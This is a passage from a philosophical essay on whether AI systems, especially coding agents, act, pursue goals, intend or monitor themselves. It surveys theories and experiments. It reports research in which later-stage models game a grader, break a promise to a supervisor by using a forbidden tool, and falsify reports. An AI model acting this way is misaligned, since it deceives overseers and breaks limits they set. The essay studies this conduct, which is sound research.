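The difference matters if a system behaves intelligently for the wrong reasons. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each remark in a database of every possible exchange. We could predict its replies very well from the intentional stance. List can treat the database as evidence against agency, but Dennett's definition, read strictly, does not allow such evidence. Actual language models do not work like this. They memorise some passages but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, as Millière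 and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

Because List is asking about free will, he adds two conditions. The agent must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does.

When we ask why the coding agent corrected the date function instead of deleting the failing test, we assume that it could have done either. List argues that an agent's beliefs and goals can leave several options open even when the exact state of its circuits fixes what it does next, and that only the options left open by its beliefs and goals matter for choice. He says the same about people and their neurons. But a rough description of a coin toss also leaves two outcomes open, and the coin does not choose between them. So meeting List's condition about alternatives does not show that a system chooses unless we already have reason to think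 it is an agent.

His condition about control is easier to test. It requires that the agent would not have made the change without the goal, and that it still would have made the change with the same goal in slightly different circumstances. If the coding agent leaves the code alone when the user asks only for a description of the fault, but repairs it however the user words a request for a repair, its goal seems to control what it does.

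List credits a system with choice only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. His conditions therefore do not give free will to a thermostat. He thinks a chess computer fails this test too, because we could describe it as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. However, using that rule to predict a strong chess program's move in effect requires running the program, whereas anyone who knows the game can predict that it will not give its queen away for nothing. Chess programs therefore seem to pass more easily than List allows. His test does not exclude ordinary adults, and he accepts that apes and companies may also pass it.

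### Whether the description is only convenient

Some critics think talk of an AI system's beliefs is merely a convenience. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Murray Shanahan holds that we ascribe beliefs and intentions to language models out of linguistic habit and that the evidence does not warrant doing so.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model is not an agent because it only predicts the next token. Developers train models for other purposes after the prediction stage, and what a training process rewards does not fully describe what the trained system does. For example, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but this does not explain how a crow gets a nut out of its shell. The argument would also imply that people are not agents, since a neuroscientist can describe them as cells exchanging signals.

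A more serious worry is that the description may fit only some of the time. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents are not normal agents that can sustain coherent goals, because these agents inherit the faults of language models, such as inventing facts and giving in to prompts that get round their safeguards. People also misremember things and fall for tricks, so these faults do not show that a system has no goals. But if small changes in wording regularly gave the coding agent a different aim, its supposed aims would explain very little of its behaviour.

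### Representation and stable goals

Other philosophers look at what happens inside the system. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) collects five conditions that different theories require for mental representation. The system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, or owe their role to some process of selection, depending on the theory. The paper argues that language models meet all five conditions.

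Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained a second program to read the model's internal activity. This program could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers changed the activity to flip one square, the model's next move tended to be legal on the altered board. The model was apparently using its record of the board to choose moves. But later work suggests that it keeps this record using many separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb, and there is no evidence that it tries out moves in advance. A system can therefore represent its situation without making plans.

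Goldstein and Levinstein reject the familiar objection that a model which has only read about cats cannot represent them. They reply that cats caused people to write about them, and that this writing shaped the model. The objection is even weaker for the coding agent, because the files it works on are text, which it can read and change itself.

Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm verdict on whether AI systems have such dispositions. Some of their best evidence for them comes from coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones and try something else when a plan fails. The evidence against them is that the user sets the agent's goal, the agent may begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training and instructions give it a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority.

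Some of these points would count against people too. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories can still make tea, so an agent can act without forming new memories. People's habits, orders and ambitions also often conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat, because a model that behaves very differently after a slight change of wording does not seem to be pursuing one goal by various means.

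They suggest two replies. The first is that each session may produce a new agent with its own goals. The coding agent would then exist for an afternoon and want only to fix the bug. That might be enough for it to act, but not to have the lasting policies that Bratman thinks people use to govern themselves. The second is that one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. These replies lead to different predictions. If a user is happy with a repair that does not work, an agent that wants the bug fixed should object, while an agent that wants to please might say nothing.

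### Learning from consequences

Patrick Butlin's criterion for agency concerns how a system learns. In supervised learning, a system learns to give the answers its trainers supply, whereas in reinforcement learning it tries things out and receives rewards, sometimes only after many steps. An image classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, but a game-playing program can learn to sacrifice a piece for a later gain. *Machine learning, functions and goals* calls this sensitivity to the instrumental value of outputs, and argues that it makes reinforcement learners agents. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) adds that a system that uses a model of its environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

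Developers use both methods to train language models. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, reports that Butlin considers a basic chatbot a borderline case of agency. Butlin counts a chatbot tuned by reinforcement learning on human feedback as an agent, although its training rewarded single replies and not whole conversations. Butlin also considers Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to improve, clearly an agent. The coding agent does something similar when it reads a failed test and changes its approach.

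*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, denies that there is any deep reason to call these policies "agents". It asks why reinforcement learning should be more likely than text prediction to build planning into the same network. If a network trained by trial and reward ended up identical to one trained to copy an expert, it would be strange if only one of them could act. Butlin's criterion is more convincing for a system that is still learning, as the coding agent is while it works on a bug. The criterion may exclude an insect whose behaviour is entirely innate, though Burge would count such an insect as acting.

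Even if the coding agent is an agent, it may lack desires. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on radios, although he sees nothing good about their being on. Butlin thinks such a state is too isolated to be an ordinary desire. According to the slides, he holds that desires must play a part in practical reasoning and be acquired in a way that tends to make them fit together. For example, frustration may lead someone to give up one of two conflicting aims. The coding agent's aim comes directly from the user's request, so it seems to fail the second requirement, however well the agent reasons about the code.

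### Goals set by someone else

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) claim that AI systems lack even basic agency. A bacterium continually adjusts what it does to survive, whereas an AI system works within objectives that people gave it, so they think it only appears to have goals.

Many agents get their goals from outside themselves. Natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to seek food. Generations of breeders gave the sheepdog its urge to herd, and the shepherd directs it by whistle, but it is still the dog that rounds up the sheep. An employee who fixes a bug because her manager told her to is acting just as much as one who fixes a bug she found herself.

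A defender of the objection could say that the employee has her own reasons for obeying, such as keeping her job, and that the sheepdog has other wants besides herding. The coding agent may have no such reasons or wants. That would be an important difference, but it bears more on whether success matters to the agent than on whether the agent is pursuing the goal.

*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes a more precise way to rule out borrowed agency, which Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have proposed. A marionette can move like a person, but it has no mind, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about its movements explain them all. A user who reports a bug usually has no beliefs about which lines the coding agent will change, and neither do the agent's developers. The coding agent therefore passes this test, as do the sheepdog and the employee.

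Formosa and colleagues have a better case for denying that AI systems are autonomous. On their account, an autonomous agent must set its own goals, have a good range of options, and be able to examine and revise its values. They suggest that AI systems resemble people with a strongly oppressive upbringing, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise.

But such people still act, so the comparison counts against the claim that AI systems lack basic agency. The requirements for autonomy also exclude toddlers and nearly all animals. Formosa and colleagues can accept this, since they describe a bear that steals food from campers as an agent, though not a morally responsible one.

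### Life and self-maintenance

AI systems may differ from the bacterium more in what happens if they fail than in who set their goals. A bacterium that stops finding food dies. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that language models do not meet the conditions for autonomous agency, beginning with individuality, because a model is not the product of its own activity. Engineers build it and keep it running regardless of what it writes.

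Longin (2020) argues in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems meet all three of Barandiaran's conditions for minimal agency: they can distinguish themselves from their surroundings, use computing resources to affect those surroundings, and pursue goals such as reducing errors. But he also says that an agent must generate its own norms, and a goal set by a programmer does not meet this condition. If it did, a thermostat would come close to qualifying too.

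Requiring self-maintenance excludes no living animal. Even a patient who needs a machine to breathe maintains most of her own body. It is harder to explain why action should require self-maintenance. Suppose a company made a coding agent pay for its own servers from what it earned by repairing code, and shut it down when the money ran out. Its repairs would help to keep it running, but it might make the same changes to the code as before. Anyone who thinks that only the later repairs could be actions must hold that action depends on what is at stake for the agent, and not just on how the agent guides its behaviour.

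Defenders of self-maintenance hold this view. They can say that the coding agent originally failed only by the user's standards, but now it could fail by its own. This is a good account of one way success can matter to a system. But if habits can also supply norms, as Barandiaran and Rama propose, it is less obvious that only living things have norms.

### Playing a role

A language model can write as a pirate, a doctor or a frightened child. The coding agent may likewise be only playing the part of a helpful programmer and have no goals of its own, just as an actor playing a surgeon does not operate on anyone.

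An actor playing a pickpocket who really takes a wallet from someone in the front row has still taken it. Likewise, the coding agent changes real files and responds to real errors, even if it is playing a role. People play roles in ordinary life too. A shy teacher may spend thirty years acting more confident than he feels, and his pupils still learn from him.

A critic can say that the model, unlike the teacher and the actor, has no motives of its own for playing its role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's test makes this reply difficult. They think fictional characters have no minds because their authors' beliefs and desires explain what the characters do. If the language model is like an author, it has beliefs and desires. If it has none, they cannot explain what the helpful programmer does, so the test does not show that the programmer lacks a mind.

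The critic can still say that neither the model nor the programmer it portrays has a mind, but would need a further argument, perhaps from instability or the lack of a living body. Even so, the objection gives us good reason to be cautious about what the coding agent says. A convincing programmer would say that she cares about clean code, so a model could write this because it suits the part.

### Sampling and choosing

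Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models do not own what they produce. The program around the model often picks each token partly at random, giving more probable tokens a better chance, but Keshet says this randomness is not choice. When a person chooses, she takes the action as her own and can later stand by it or disown it. He thinks this requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning that her thoughts are about something for her. We can use a thermometer to learn that a room is 22 degrees, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer.

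Keshet is right about randomness, but this does not show that the coding agent makes no choices. The agent can still repair code when developers remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. If it chooses anything, it chooses between repairs, each of which may take thousands of tokens. Similarly, random activity in a woman's nerves might affect exactly how she reaches for a cup, even though she decided to have a drink.

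Keshet also argues that models select outputs by statistical patterns and do not recognise reasons. Some reasoning models write out several solutions and then pick one that is especially likely, agrees with most of the others or gets the best score. Keshet denies that such a model endorses the solution as its own. But the statistical description does not settle whether models recognise reasons, because a system could do so through statistical processes. He also says that models do not sample during training. This is true of training on text prediction, but in reinforcement learning a model produces its own outputs and learns from the rewards they receive.

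Keshet's example of inconsistency is more persuasive. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. A barrister may argue opposite cases for different clients, but she can usually say what she thinks herself. If a model had no settled view behind its arguments, it would be hard to identify its commitments.

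Commitment to a plan is easier to find in AI systems than other kinds of commitment. A coding agent that writes a plan and follows it without reopening each decision treats the plan much as planning agents treat an intention in Bratman's account. Keshet would say that the plan still means nothing to the coding agent. His conditions would also exclude infants and most animals, but they are conditions for moral responsibility, so he can still accept that infants and animals act.

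### Choosing a frame

Some of these disagreements may come from drawing different boundaries. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent can be judged only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four choices: where the system ends, which causal variables to consider, what counts as having a goal, and what counts as adapting.

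The language model alone produces probabilities and never changes a file, but the model and the program around it can together repair the code. If we also include the user who sets the task and approves the result in the system, the agent might be a team. List thinks the agent is the whole high-level system, not the computer it runs on, just as a person is not her brain.

Different ideas of what counts as adapting help to explain another dispute. Formosa and colleagues describe language models as static, whereas Goldstein and Levinstein say that these models can learn from examples in a prompt. The numerical weights that store what a model has learned usually stay fixed after training, so the model is static in that sense, but it does adapt its answers as a conversation goes on.

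Goals need a frame too, because behaviour alone does not determine them. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent tries to get the highest total. If every outcome is assigned zero, every possible behaviour achieves the highest total, so anything a system does is consistent with that reward function. We could also say that a rock rolling downhill has the goal of reaching the bottom. To exclude such descriptions, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that make behaviour easier to predict.

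The examples given by Abel and colleagues support the claim that agency depends on the choice of frame, but not their conclusion that the choice is arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but a passenger on the platform has a good reason to measure it against the platform. Similarly, someone who wants to stop a coding agent from deleting files should count the program that carries out its commands as part of the agent. Barandiaran would add that some systems draw their own boundaries, as a bacterium does when it rebuilds its membrane. Frame-dependence does not count against the agency of machines in particular, since the boundary between a person and the stick she is holding also depends on what we are trying to explain.

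### Where reflection makes a difference

The criteria differ in whether they require reflective self-control. The table gives each criterion's verdict on a typical coding agent and shows whether adding reflective self-control would change it. It leaves out frame-dependence, which gives no verdict of its own.

| Criterion | Coding agent | Humans and animals it may exclude | Would reflective self-control change the verdict? |
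|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation as a choosing agent (List) | Probably passes | None clearly | No |
| Representation and stable goals (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Represents things, but stable goals uncertain | None clearly | It could be evidence of stable goals |
| Learning from consequences (Butlin) | Probably passes | Animals with entirely innate behaviour | No |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Fails | None | No |
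| Autonomy (Formosa and colleagues) | Fails | Toddlers and nearly all animals | Partly |
| Commitment (Keshet) | Fails | Infants and most animals | Only if its states had meaning for it |

If engineers proved that a coding agent could reflect on its motives and control them, Formosa and colleagues would have to withdraw one of their main reasons for denying that it is autonomous. They could still object that it had few meaningful options. Keshet would ask whether the agent's thoughts about its motives meant anything to it. The proof would not change Barandiaran and Almendros's assessment, because the agent would still not be the product of its own activity.

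If philosophers gave up the reflective threshold and agreed that a spider crossing a table is acting, there would be one less obstacle to saying that the coding agent acts. Barandiaran and Almendros would still exclude it because it does not maintain itself, and Goldstein and Levinstein would still want to know whether its goals are stable. If List is right, the coding agent might be one of Frankfurt's wantons, or something more if it can evaluate its motives. On Barandiaran and Almendros's view it is not even a wanton, because wantons are agents.

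## Experiments on goals and intentions in AI systems

A system can have goals without being a full-blown agent, and researchers have begun to test for goals in AI systems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. It compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that the system pursues a certain goal with some degree of skill, and the other that it chooses at random. The more the first prediction improves on the second, the more goal-directed the system is by this measure.

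### A mouse and some cheese

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or its right and runs one way or the other. Let reaching the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. The prediction for a mouse that wants the cheese, but may be clumsy, is

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / (sum of exp(β × value) over all options)

where β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. If β is 0, it runs left or right at random. For any given rate of success, this formula describes the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its skill. Randomness of this kind is called entropy, and the measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

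Suppose the mouse runs to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The prediction fits best when β is about 1.1. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to what the mouse does, minus the same average for a coin toss:

(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The score is measured in nats, which means that the logarithms are natural. A mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always turns right scores 0, because we can predict its behaviour perfectly without knowing where the cheese is.

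The measure has some odd results. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it fails consistently. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative in such cases if this result seems wrong. A thermostat that never makes a mistake also gets the highest possible score for its one decision. The score therefore reflects how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, but not whether anything inside the system represents the goal.

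A system that scores low on a task may be pursuing the goal but lack the skill to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore tests what a model can do on parts of a task, then measures how much of that ability it uses on the whole task. If a model can take careful measurements but stops after one when the task calls for many, it lacks persistence rather than skill. The paper tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not fully use their abilities, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

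### What an action is for

An action has many effects, and the agent usually intends only some of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to identify the intended ones. Roughly, an agent does *a* in order to bring about an outcome if some alternative to *a* would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome.

For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. It uses the smallest set of outcomes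 that, if they were going to happen anyway, would make the alternative as good as the action taken.

The definition depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They conclude that Louis did not intend the death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. This reasoning does not apply to Davidson's climber, who knows whom he is holding. The definition concerns the purpose of a decision, but the climber did not decide anything, so the definition does not explain what makes a movement an action.

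We often can't find out what an AI system believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system does something else. This is like giving a rat free pellets to see whether it stops pressing the lever. They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the right, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A program that had trained with coins in various places did change course.

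They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests its first answer was meant to get him help.

Another example shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it. More probably, the added sentence made the purpose of the instructions clearer, or gave more weight to GPT-4's training to avoid harm. Adding words to a prompt to guarantee an outcome may also change much else that affects the response.

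### Looking for a map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent's behaviour and also tried to find out what it took its situation to be. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, a text grid in which it had to move one square at a time around walls to a goal. It made the best possible move 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to where the goal was and not just to familiar layouts.

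They then trained a second network to read the model's internal activity, as other researchers had done with Othello-GPT. This network correctly identified about 70 per cent of the squares. It placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was poor at finding walls. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid decoded from its activity. These mistakes may be like that of a person who walks to the wrong hotel room while trying to get to her own.

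The evidence that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves is suggestive but not strong. The model had only four possible moves, so some of its mistakes would count as correct moves by chance even on a bad map. Across all its moves, the real grid was a slightly better predictor than the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity. This worked only when they altered every layer of the network at once, so they have not shown that the model relies on the map they decoded.

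Evidence of a plan was weaker still. Another network, using activity from just before the model moved, could predict the model's next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. It could predict five moves in a row at most about 7 per cent of the time, using activity from before the model had started to reason in writing, though guessing would succeed only 0.1 per cent of the time.

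The model also had something like a bad habit of picking up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked its path, it always fetched the key and reached the goal, but when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, this association was competing with the goal in its instructions, much as a person's habit can compete with what they now want.

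### Whose wishes count

The goal a user sets may not be the one that guides the model. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often scores the model's work. A model could learn to do what its users want or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, and its behaviour will look the same either way as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished between these two possibilities by changing what models believed.

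The researchers trained two copies of each model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. For the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers used these documents rather than simply telling the models what the grader wanted, because a model might disbelieve a direct statement or realise that it was being tested. None of the documents was meant to describe models acting on these preferences, so that the copies would have no such behaviour to imitate. If each copy then wrote code in the style it thought the grader liked, it was probably following the grader.

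Describing only one party's preferences had not worked. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model read that European law required a certain style, it inferred that the leadership would approve of obeying the law and adopted the style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences prevents this kind of inference.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and that model had moved towards users compared with the original model. Even so, the method seems more reliable for comparing models than for identifying whom a single model is trying to please.

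Højmark and colleagues' main result compares models from four stages of a version of OpenAI's o3 training process that had no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided with the grader more, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Their preferences between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

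Another experiment tested whether the models would keep a promise. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others believed the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
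|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the models could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The late model's behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, and changed as we would expect if it wanted the grader's approval. This comes close to what Heyes and Dickinson asked for in animals, which was behaviour that changes sensibly when an experimenter changes a belief. The result is weaker evidence about desire, because nobody made the grader's approval less attractive to the model.

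### A devaluation test for machines

The experiment that put rats off their pellets did change what they wanted. We could do something similar with a language-model agent by letting it learn through trial and error that one command earns blue tokens and another earns green ones, both of which count towards its task. We would then take the commands away and let it learn that blue tokens had become worthless. Finally, we would restore the commands but hide what they produced. If the agent now used the command for blue tokens less than a copy that had instead learned that green tokens were worthless, it would have passed the same test as the rats.

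Experiments on machines have an advantage over experiments on rats, because the two groups can start out exactly alike. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing copies of a system that differ only in their history. They also distinguish a change that lasts only while a text is in the model's context from one that persists in a new conversation because training has altered the network. A test of habit would need the second kind of change. Experimenters could reward the blue command a hundred times in one copy and many thousands of times in another, then see whether the second copy kept using it after the tokens lost their value.

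An agent with access to the whole history could pass the test by reading it. Passing would show that the agent can work out which command is worth using, but the agent might also be writing what a sensible character would do next. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving the same text to other models and asking them to predict the result. If they can, the result does not distinguish a real change in the agent from a plausible continuation of the text.

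It is unclear whether anyone has run a full devaluation test on a language-model agent. Such a test would add evidence on whether an agent's behaviour depends on how much it currently values a result. The test with the useless key is one of the closest, but the model had not first worked for keys and then learned that they were worthless. Ward's test makes an outcome certain without making it less desirable, and Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about what would please the grader.

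### States that resemble intentions

Rats can pass a devaluation test without intending anything in Bratman's sense, which involves settling on a plan. The philosopher Iwan Williams looked for states of this kind inside language models. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, he explains that he compares them with five typical features of human intentions:

- They direct behaviour and do not just describe the world. Believing that there is beer in the fridge differs from intending to put some there.
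- They can concern the distant future, such as retirement.
- They can be abstract, like an intention to get a well-paid job.
- They involve commitment, as in Bratman's account: people do not keep reopening a question they have settled.
- They shape further planning, as the woman's decision to resign ruled out taking on a new project.

Williams examined two kinds of internal state. The first, called a function vector, represents a task and causes the model to perform it. For example, a model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, up" will probably continue with "down", and researchers can isolate the function vector for giving opposites. The second, called an output feature, affects which words the model is likely to produce. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, for instance, some output features represent a possible last word before the model has written the rest of the line.

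*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Williams thinks both kinds of state can be abstract, plausibly direct behaviour, and can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. They do less well on commitment and planning. For example, a model that is going to end its line with "hat" may still let "cat" influence what it writes. In his abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Williams calls the result mixed. He doubts that there is a clean yes-or-no answer to whether models have intentions.

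In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues found signs of longer foresight. From a model's activity before it starts to reply, they could predict features of the whole reply, such as its length, the characters in a story, and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. Predictability alone doesn't show that the model has a plan, since we can also predict where a ball will land from its speed as it leaves someone's hand. To show that a model has settled on an answer, we would need to know that this early activity controls the reply and persists when something pushes the model towards a different answer.

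Agents do not always hold on to a goal when experimenters change it. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of agents managing simulated investments, found that after such a change, agents that had drifted from their assigned goal usually described their goal as a mixture, such as making a profit while keeping emissions low. This could be a sensible compromise or a failure to settle on anything, and we cannot tell which from what the agents said.

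### Behaviour and what lies behind it

Friedman and Duede think that looking inside models in this way is too fragile a basis for attributing beliefs, desires or intentions to them. Researchers usually find an internal state, check it against a list of features, and conclude that it is, say, a belief if it has enough of them. But other states might have the same features. A barrister can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. To find out if she believes it, we would check whether she still treats him as innocent outside the trial, such as when deciding whether to lend him money. A network trained to detect which sentences a model treats as true cannot yet distinguish belief from this kind of acceptance.

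They make a similar point about the rhyming model. People often choose a way of carrying out one plan that leaves a second one open. Someone driving to a restaurant that may be full, for example, might take the road that passes another one. So the influence of "cat" does not show that the model had failed to commit to "hat". We would have to see how it behaves in a range of situations, such as when a slightly better rhyme turns up halfway through the line.

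Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with behaviour, varying a model's training, instructions, tools and how much of a conversation it can see. They still want researchers to study what happens inside the model. In an analogy they borrow from neuroscience, nobody could discover flight by examining an ostrich feather, but someone who has watched birds fly knows what to ask about feathers.

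It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether an AI system has an intention or is imitating one. A language model might produce behaviour that suggests an intention by drawing on descriptions in its training text. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or tried to induce comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation. Testing a model in more situations will not help much if the training text covers those situations too.

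Imitation does not explain every result equally well. The CoinRun programs learned by trial and error, not from text about collecting coins. The o3 result is also hard to explain as imitation, because models from each stage of training received the same sort of documents, but those from later stages followed the grader more. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the later models were just better at absorbing the documents, and did not think this explained the change. That explanation seems unlikely, since the models' preferences between users and leadership hardly changed.

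Both experiments still mainly measure behaviour, which supports Friedman and Duede's view. But the experiments work because the experimenters controlled what the systems had learned. When such control is impossible, evidence from inside the model may be the best way to choose between explanations of its behaviour, provided that changing the model's internal state also changes what it does.

### Goal pursuit, intention or acting for a reason

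The case for goal pursuit is the strongest. The grid-world model adjusted its route to the position of the goal and fetched a key when it needed one. The possibility that it was imitating people does not seriously weaken the case, because a system that learned to pursue goals by imitation would still be pursuing them, just as a child who learns to look for lost toys by copying her brother is really looking for them.

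The evidence for intention depends on how the word is defined. On Ward's definition, some of these systems probably do act to bring about particular outcomes. Bratman's definition also requires commitment, and there is little direct evidence that the states found so far involve it. A coding agent can write a plan and follow it, but perhaps only because the plan is still in the text it reads at each step. Relying on a written plan might be enough for commitment, since people rely on diaries too. An experimenter could test for commitment as with the chimpanzees and their figs, by offering the agent a slightly better option halfway through the plan.

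Whether any of these systems acts for a reason is harder to say. Glock holds that an agent can act for a reason without having the concept of one. On his view, the late o3 model may have done so when it acted in light of what it took the grader to reward. For Korsgaard, a rational being also asks whether a consideration justifies what it is about to do. In one excerpt that Højmark and colleagues chose to publish, the late model writes that OpenAI's leadership objects to broken promises, concludes that the grader will probably only check whether the tests pass, and breaks its promise. It considers what will earn approval, but not whether earning approval justifies breaking the promise.

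## Experiments on self-monitoring and self-evaluation in AI systems

The late o3 model would need three capacities to ask whether approval was worth a broken promise and to act on the answer. It would have to detect a state of its own, such as a pull towards pleasing the grader, and evaluate that pull by judging whether to act on it. Its judgement would then have to govern what it did. An agent can have some of these capacities without the others. Hampton's monkeys could detect the state of their memories, but nothing suggests that they evaluated their desire for peanuts. Frankfurt's unwilling addict evaluates his craving, but his judgement does not govern what he does.

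Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) argued that an AI system could be a person only if it could reflect on its aims and get itself to change, and cited Frankfurt's second-order volitions in support. Ward knew of no study that had tested an AI system for this ability. Most of the relevant experiments since then concern detection.

### Noticing a planted thought

A language model could describe its thoughts convincingly just by imitating its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tried to get round this problem by planting a thought in the model and asking whether it noticed. They recorded the model's internal activity when it was about to talk about a certain word and subtracted its average activity for other words. They then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an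 injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's models from 2025, noticed and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It also reported the concept before writing anything related to it, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own output. Hampton took a similar precaution by showing his monkeys the test pictures only after they had chosen whether to take the test.

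The researchers had told the model what to look for, which seems to have helped a great deal. When they asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. The researchers think a fairly simple mechanism might be responsible, one that reacts when activity does not fit the context. Such a mechanism would detect a state of the model but would not give it a broad view of its internal states.

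Another experiment tested whether a model can tell if it meant to say a word. The researchers asked for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in the model's answer themselves with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. But if the researchers planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity from before the answer, it tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. Planting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. The model was therefore apparently checking the word against its own earlier state, which is a real form of self-monitoring.

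### A workspace for reportable thoughts

According to global workspace theory, most of what a brain does is unconscious, but at any moment a little information becomes available to many processes at once, so that we can report it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude models. They started from states that a model could put into words, whether or not it did so. For each layer of the network, they calculated

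J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

where h_layer is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, from which the model produces a token. The average covers a thousand texts and every later position in each, so J captures what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Applying J to the activity at one moment gives a ranked list of words.

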